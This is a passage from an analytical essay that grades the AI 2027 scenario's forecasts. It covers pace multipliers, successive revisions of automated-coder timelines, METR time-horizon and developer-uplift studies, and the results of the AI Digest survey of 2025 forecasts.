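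The late 2025 stage is easier to judge, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) marked it correct. It noted that companies were releasing models more often and that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of the same base model. One reader gave the prediction only a B or B-minus, because the scenario never defined "frequently" and the reader had pictured daily or weekly retraining. An author replied that the scenario places retraining that frequent in early 2027. The prediction seems right, though it was modest.

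Cursor was already updating Composer as often as every five hours, more frequently than the daily updates AI 2027 describes for Agent-2 in January 2027. But Composer learns a much narrower skill than Agent-2, and nobody has shown that daily updates make a general model better at research. A leading company might also be updating an internal model every day without outsiders knowing.

### Turning a story into a speed

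The authors' method for checking the scenario has four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will probably go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account or going in a different direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Make the rest of the forecast faster or slower to match.

The third step produces a "pace of progress" multiplier. At 1x, reality is keeping up with the scenario, and at 0.5x it is moving half as fast. For a single metric, the calculation is

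pace = (time the scenario takes to reach the observed value) / (time reality took)

For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. Counting from the start of April to the end of each month, the increase took seven months in reality and three in the scenario, a pace of 3/7, or about 0.43. The authors' figure was 0.44.

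The same approach gives a much lower figure for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software. The best score at publication was about 72%, and AI 2027 forecast 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If the forecast score rises in a straight line, the actual gain was 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or roughly 0.19 times the predicted pace.

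### The February 2026 grading

The first grading compared 15 numerical predictions with events up to the end of 2025. It found that actual progress was 58–66% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the method used to combine the results, and settled on roughly 65%.

Revenue was the scenario's clearest success. OpenAI's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The computing power available to AI companies also grew roughly as fast as the authors had expected. The largest training run may have been an exception, because the authors thought no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which was released before the scenario.

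Research speed-up had the lowest pace of the metrics that matter most to the scenario, at about 0.17. The authors call this metric "AI software R&D uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research as a whole. It is lower than coding uplift because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. The 0.17 does not mean that uplift grew at a sixth of the expected rate, because the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025 after publication, partly because a METR trial found that programmers took longer with AI tools. By the end of 2025, their estimate had only risen to about where they originally thought it had started.

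The pace formula handles this badly. Suppose a runner expects to start at the 5 km mark and run at 10 km an hour, but actually starts at the beginning of the course. After half an hour at the expected speed, the runner has reached 5 km, and the formula gives a pace of zero. The runner is behind schedule, but slowing down the rest of the forecast would be the wrong correction.

The result for the time horizon depends on which forecast is graded. The original scenario included a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow, but its authors had made a mistake in generating the curve, which they corrected in December 2025. Actual progress was 0.66x as fast as the original curve predicted, but 1.04x as fast as predicted by a central run of their April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

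The original curve is the fairer test of the published forecast, because forecasters should not replace a prediction after seeing some of the results. The corrected curve is a better test of the model behind the forecast. Choosing one over the other would change an average of five equally weighted categories by almost eight percentage points.

The forecasters also went through the text of their scenario and found that most of its descriptions were on pace. Consumer agents struggled to attract users in 2025, while coding agents spread quickly. AI 2027 had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the real gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months. Some of the correct descriptions are weak evidence of forecasting skill. For example, the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when the scenario was published,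 and the forecasters called that prediction easy.

### The August 2026 revision

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's speed, partly because revenue was further ahead of the scenario by spring than before, and the leading company's valuation had caught up with the scenario's.

The rest came from changes to the set of predictions. The authors dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025 because they were old. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data. Finally, they replaced their single estimate of research speed-up with separate estimates for public models and for those inside companies.

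Dropping old predictions is defensible, because a slow start in mid-2025 is weak evidence about the speed of progress a year later. But it removed SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, which raised the average without any change in actual progress. Dropping the old compute predictions probably lowered the average, since most of those had been on pace. The increase from 65% to 70–90% is therefore weaker evidence that progress sped up than it appears.

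The largest remaining miss was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey used to measure it. In a discussion with readers, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that this measure might not belong in the average, because AI does not improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would have raised the estimate again.

The authors judged that the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up very well, but that the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. It predicted that China would begin to nationalize its AI research and direct most new chips to one enormous site, and the authors saw no sign of either. They were about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the American ones. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but judged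 that OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

### From a speed to a date

January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of its speed, those 21 months of progress take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the January stage to December 2027. The same calculation for the other stages gives these dates:

| Stage of learning | In the scenario | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
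| Daily updates to the weights | January 2027 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Richer memory and more efficient learning | March 2027 | March 2028 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| Learning efficiency closer to a human's | September 2027 | December 2028 | June 2028 | December 2027 |

The August update applies this method to the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the scenario, the automated coder also arrives in January 2027. The update uses 75% as its working figure, which moves the arrival to mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave this result little weight and moved his own forecast by only one month.

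Even if the multiplier is right, simply dividing by it probably gives dates that are too early. In February the authors calculated that at a constant 65% pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, the period shifted to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

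The table also looks more precise than the original forecast. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At one-fifth the speed, the eight months between daily updates and the September stage would become more than three years.

### What the multiplier can and cannot show

The most obvious weakness is that the authors graded their own work. However, they published their estimates in a spreadsheet, which lets others check them, and their choice of figures in February was reassuring. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They used the lower category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want one subject to count for almost half the result.

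That choice makes a large difference. If the seven compute predictions had an average pace of 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58% to produce the overall 75%. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on computing power could defend the higher figure, while someone who cares about what AI can do would prefer the lower one. The authors made the second argument, which seems better because their main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI.

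The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside project, gives some protection against selective grading. Someone in Hamburg who helps businesses adopt AI, and has no connection with the authors, extracted 53 predictions from the scenario. AI agents search for evidence each week, and that person approves every change in a prediction's status. The tracker covers many more claims than the 15 numbers and shows the evidence on each one. But it relies on one person's judgment, and sorting predictions by status doesn't by itself show how fast events are moving.

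A more basic problem is that a single multiplier assumes every prediction is off by the same factor. In the first grading, the pace ranged from about 0.17 for research speed-up to above 1 for revenue. An average of such different numbers may describe none of them well, and some predicted events, such as China nationalizing its AI companies, may never happen.

The record so far also tests the less controversial half of the forecast. The authors wrote that their predictions for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they predicted faster progress than those trends implied, because they expected AI to speed up AI research. Someone who expected the trends to continue without accelerating would have made similar predictions for the first 21 months. Knowing how much AI speeds up research would help tell the two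 views apart, but the authors found this the hardest quantity to measure.

Their checks for the end of 2026 have a similar problem. In the scenario, the leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. The revenue and valuation are easy to look up. For the 80% time horizon, the April 2025 model gives about three working weeks, but a version of their newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, gives about a year. With a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 17, so a time horizon of ten weeks would be well ahead of the first forecast and far behind the second. The forecasters doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the intelligence explosion would begin in 2027.

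The multiplier is an even weaker guide to continual learning, because none of the metrics discussed in the gradings measures whether a system improves with experience. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that learning will slip by the same proportion as revenue and computing power. But in the scenario, the March and September advances come from AI systems doing research, so they depend most on research speed-up, which had the lowest pace of the capability measures in February. If that pace is the better guide, those two stages could arrive much later than the dates in the table, even if daily updates to the weights come on time.

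## Forecast dates for superhuman coding and how they moved

Kokotajlo expects continual learning to come soon after AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company, so his date for continual learning depends on his date for that takeover. He and Eli Lifland have revised their forecasts of the takeover at least four times since AI 2027 came out. They moved their dates one to two years later during 2025, then earlier by more than that in 2026.

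### The two coding milestones

AI 2027 came with a forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Under the full definition, a superhuman coder gets as much done as an AI company would if it replaced each of its programmers with 30 copies of its best one, all working at 30 times human speed. For a company with 100 programmers, that means 3,000 copies of the best programmer, each doing a month's work in a day.

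An automated coder is an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers and, using 5% of the company's computing power, code as fast as they do without AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made this the main milestone in December 2025, in place of the superhuman coder, and noted that it requires less efficiency. An automated coder should arrive first, so comparing forecasts for the two milestones understates any delay. A forecaster who moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an automated coder has in effect delayed their forecast for the same milestone by more than two years.

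Neither milestone requires continual learning. In his part of the same post, Kokotajlo named continual learning and the amount of data that AI needs as the two most plausible limits of current AI. But he thought companies might automate nearly all of their research anyway, by training on the work of every deployed agent, updating the weights regularly and giving agents huge collections of files.

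### Five sets of dates

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

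All rows except the last are medians. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition also requires it to be an automated coder, so Lifland's median for the automated coder moved earlier by at least two years between August and November.

The April 2025 model had two versions. One extended METR's time horizon trend and gave a median of 2027. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, added time for skills the benchmark leaves out, and gave December 2028. Lifland's own median was later, 2030, because he suspected the model was missing something.

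In December 2025 the forecasters replaced it with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the comparable version of the old one. They broke down the difference roughly like this:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
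| Experiments also need computing power | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |

The old model overestimated how much AI would help early on, partly because it did not account for new ideas getting harder to find and partly because it had a bug. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the revision therefore came from correcting their own reasoning, which they could have done in April.

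Lifland then added about 18 months to the new model's date for the automated coder, to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. His resulting median was mid-2032 according to the December post, but early 2032 according to the April 2026 update. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that the milestone was less than five years away and kept the model's median.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers misreported the new dates by comparing the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, and some attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

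According to the same post, Lifland's median for that kind of AI was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it earlier five times in a row, to 2031 by April 2025. A forecaster who fully accounted for the evidence each time would not usually move in the same direction so often, so he may have reacted too little. Later in 2025 he pushed his median back to 2035, shortly before progress surprised him again.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier. METR had improved its set of tasks, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code's annualized revenue had also passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo's revision was consistent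 with what he had written in December, that continued benchmark trends and strong revenue growth would move him towards earlier dates.

He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, that removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, this accounts for about six months of his shift.

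The August update described its changes as slight, though Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about seven months. AI Futures Project gave 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. AI Futures Project quotes Lifland as calling his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo, apart from the model's settings, "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents still had to go.

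### Extending the time horizon

The December 2025 model extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. It then adjusts for likely changes in computing power, staff and AI's help with research. Thousands of simulations with different settings produce the range of dates.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon superhuman coding requires. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every four months, this uncertainty alone could move the forecast date by almost three and a half years.

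Forecasts also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The post also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. If both estimates are reasonable, a company could still need its programmers even if AI had a time horizon of decades on one kind of work.

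The trend may also bend. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect doublings to get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a steady exponential never gets there. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. Ten doublings that start at four months take 40 months if the pace stays the same. They take 26 months if each is 10% quicker than the last, and 64 if each is 10% slower. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential would move his own date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034.

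There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates, compares the old growth rate of about 3.3x a year with a newer one of 10x. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets, because they can't keep increasing that share. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December, but by April he was assuming a faster trend.

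Thomas Kwa of METR objected to how much depends on this one setting. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he found that changing how quickly doublings get easier could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He also thought the AI Futures Model's 33 settings made it hard to understand and prone to fitting its data too closely.

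Kwa's alternative has eight settings and doesn't use a time horizon. If AI can do a share f of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x, and that it would rise along an S-shaped curve as models improved. f never reaches 100%, but in the median simulation it passes 99% in 2032. He built the model in about 15 hours with deliberately cautious assumptions, so the exact year deserves little weight. The model is useful mainly because it still predicts very powerful AI in the early 2030s without the AI Futures Model's most disputed assumption.

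### Whether equal jumps are equally hard

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a more basic assumption in October. METR's original method gives each AI model a curve,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The equation assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount.

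Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks not used for fitting, their estimates beat those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried, including several forms of the Brier score.

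This does little to undermine the recent trend. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying abilities instead of their time horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. So METR's graph may track ability well even where its time estimates are poor.

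The tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied went up to about 30 hours, while Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year is about 2,000 hours, or six more doublings. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate over that range. The time horizon could jump without much improvement in AI if two-week tasks are hardly harder than two-day tasks, or stall while models keep getting better if they are much harder.

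### Forecasting from coding uplift

In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, of which they preferred coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they extend the trend in uplift minus one. If U₀ is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one, the wait is

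d × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and automation at 20x. Reaching 20x takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Each of the other rows changes one estimate.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automation at | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
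| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The choice of endpoint affects the forecast date much less here than it does with the time horizon. The full AI Futures Model puts automation at an uplift of about 32x, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. The full model also lets uplift grow faster as AI approaches complete automation, which is one reason Kokotajlo's published median was half a year earlier than May 2028.

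A reader of the update asked why any speed-up of human programmers should show that a company could manage without them, since multiplying their output by 20 gives nothing if they do nothing. An author replied, in the discussion on AI Futures Project, that AI was gradually taking over more of the work and would eventually do all of it, so uplift indicates how close that point is. This is reasonable, but under Kwa's formula a 20x uplift corresponds to AI doing 95% of the work, and the last 5% could include the decisions that are hardest to hand over.

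The other new method uses revenue. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but readers pointed out that it can rise because more customers adopt the same models, or fall because competitors cut prices.

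All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the settings for each method, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had already seen results from the simple uplift model when he chose his settings.

### How much AI was speeding up programmers

The best-designed studies give the lowest estimates of how much AI speeds up developers. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without, chosen at random. AI made them about 20% slower on average, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later trial found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x.

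METR (2026) said in February that this later result probably understates the benefit. Developers were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the trial missed some of the keenest users of AI. It also paid $50 an hour instead of $150. METR expected the problem to get worse as people relied more on AI.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on what people believe about their own speed. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x. People may be doing extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

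The same respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The first two figures imply that the uplift above 1x doubled in about seven months, while the forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, a seven-month doubling time would put the automated coder in early 2029, and a 20-month doubling time would put it in 2033. Most of the respondents' work was presumably unlike programming at a leading AI company, but their answers show that many users did not expect steady exponential growth.

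Anthropic's staff reported much faster growth in uplift, from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x about seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, a doubling time of two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo raised it further, to five months, in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two uplift figures are also not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is the median for a group of heavy Claude Code users and the later one is a geometric mean.

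Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work before AI, and AI did not help with the other half, a standard economic model gives a researcher uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The answer barely changes with different assumptions about how easily researchers can substitute coding for other work. If coding can't replace much other work, researchers spend less time coding, so the speed-up per hour of coding must have been even larger to produce eight times as much code.

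The amount of code is a weak measure of uplift because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same task, and people now write programs they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code were inflated by the same factor, the real increase would be about 4.4x and the researcher uplift about 2x. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5x, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

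These figures are for overall research, and the uplift for coding alone is higher. Kwa's simplest version implies a coding uplift of 8x, or about 4.4x after the correction for wordiness. Kokotajlo's 2x therefore looks low for Anthropic, unless much of the extra code was nearly worthless. Kokotajlo's formula gives August 2027 if it starts from 4.4x.

Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long contributors' daily output in a software project that began in April 2025 would have taken without AI. The estimates rose through mid-2026, but Epoch AI called this suggestive, not proof that AI caused the rise.

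### The November 2026 revision

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Patel also cited, changed the forecasts most. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says METR found that Anthropic's score on an internal index of many tests had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before. The rise was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That makes the acceleration from AI alone

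1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the earlier pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

They tried several quick methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. Staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7x had a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use the same recent data, much of it from one company.

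The estimate of 1.7x could also be badly wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the figure were 1.1x, with the same 80% share, the acceleration from AI would be only 1.08x. METR also concluded that growth in training computation did not explain the change, but the public version of its report left out the evidence for this.

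However, the 1.7x fits Kwa's earlier calculation. He used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed grows with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, because experiments still need computing power. Under that formula, 1.7x overall requires a researcher uplift of about 2.6x, close to the 2.5x Kwa estimated in July from different data. Anthropic had said in April that AI's effect was well short of doubling its overall pace, which is compatible with both estimates.

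The AI Futures Model did much worse. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. In its first clear test, the model forecast progress that was too slow, after its developers had spent much of 2025 correcting its predecessor for forecasting progress that was too fast. Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown errors would also have made his forecast worse.

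Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that many other people moved their dates earlier after METR's report, though many remained sceptical. The part of the forecasters' revision most relevant to continual learning was a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such an AI might still not meet Patel's test, because the forecasters' earlier definition gives it three months and a large technology company's resources to prepare, while Patel wants it to learn a job by doing it.

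### Scoring a date that assumes no slowdown

No company had announced an automated coder by early December 2026, and none of the median forecast dates for one had passed. Kokotajlo and Halstead had each given about a 10% chance that one would arrive by January 2027, so the year ending without one would count very little against either forecast.

The milestone will also be hard to recognise, because it depends on whether a company would rather give up its programmers or its AI, and no company is likely to test this. Outsiders may not know what a company's best internal model can do, so a fair judge would need access to the company or a substitute measure, such as the share of coding projects that AI finishes without help.

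Since August, the authors have also assumed in their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Before then, their supporting material implied that they had allowed for government action and other deliberate delays, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The change makes the forecasts clearer and separates the technical question of how fast AI can develop from the political question of whether it will be deliberately slowed.

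But it makes a missed date much harder to score. Suppose the leading companies stop training new models for six months in 2027, and an automated coder arrives in March 2028. Kokotajlo could reasonably argue that it would otherwise have arrived in September 2027, two months before his median. If it arrives by November 2027 despite the pause, he is right without any adjustment. Because a slowdown can excuse a miss but can't undo a success, the record will look better than it should unless the judges set the rules in advance.

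Forecasters could cancel the forecast if a pause lasts longer than, say, three months, or move the date by the length of the pause. Either rule would need a definition of a pause. For example, Anthropic's decision on 30 November to stop the general release of new advanced models kept those models from most customers, but its own researchers could still use AI to write code.

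## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Two of AI 2027's authors, Lifland and Dean, also helped run a survey that they could score after only a year. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked people to forecast benchmark scores, risk ratings, company revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. The median forecast was close on several benchmarks, but it was about half the true figure for revenue and three times the true figure for public concern.

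### Who answered

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. The respondents included some experienced forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

Most respondents were early in their careers. Epoch AI found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Only about 15% of all respondents therefore had more than five years' experience.

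Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's summary leaves out the word "cognitive", which makes the forecast sound bolder because it then seems to include physical work. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

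### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

Each respondent gave a median for each question they chose to answer, and the group's forecast for a question is the median of those answers. The last column shows the actual rise divided by the rise the group expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means the figure rose twice as much as expected.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise / expected rise |
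|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real problems in open-source software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks in ordinary computer programs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
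| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

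Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right, except for Cybench. But it wrote this when the highest known OSWorld score was 66.3%, and later corrected the figure to 72.6%. The correction increased the forecast error from about 6 points to almost 13, so the forecasters clearly underestimated scores on two of the five benchmarks.

The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly by luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined median was within a point of the correct answer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it, and a different mix would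 have produced a different median.

The timing affected individual rankings too. Kokotajlo came 41st of all 413 ranked forecasters, but 8th among those who answered before o3. Lifland kept his name off the leaderboard because he was in charge of judging the outcomes and choosing the scoring method.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven questions the share was about 77%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated respondents. However, a few hundred ranges for the same seven outcomes are much weaker evidence of calibration than ranges for a few hundred separate questions. With two more questions like the one on revenue, the same respondents would have looked overconfident.

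### Why the forecasts missed

Epoch AI found that many of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

An outdated starting point probably contributed to the miss as well. The survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the 27-point rise implied by the median forecast to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the miss. The outcome is also slightly uncertain because Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which its model solved 32, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence.

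Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, as AI 2027's was. They argued that companies worked hard to improve their scores on this test and that reasoning models were well suited to it. Some also started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3 and expected scores to keep rising quickly, to about 90%. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded that o3 score because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score at the end of December 2024 was 62%, so this starting point was about ten points too high.

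The revenue forecast had two problems of similar size. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew about 4.8 times in 2025, while many respondents wrote that they expected it to double or triple. The median of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The whole error can be written as

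30.4 / 16 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

The first factor comes from the outdated baseline and the second from underestimating growth. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because the mistake is clear in only 2 of the 33 written explanations.

Respondents could have made a better forecast by extending the revenue trends in the survey's own background figures. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Another 16 months at that rate would have taken it to about $18 billion. Anthropic's had grown from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate would have taken it to about $6 billion. The total is around $25 billion, much closer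 to the outcome than the median forecast. Respondents perhaps assumed that such fast growth had to slow down, which is usually a sensible assumption about companies.

Public concern about AI hardly changed. The question used a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to raise the share naming AI. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The poll can miss people who are quite worried about AI but think another problem is more important.

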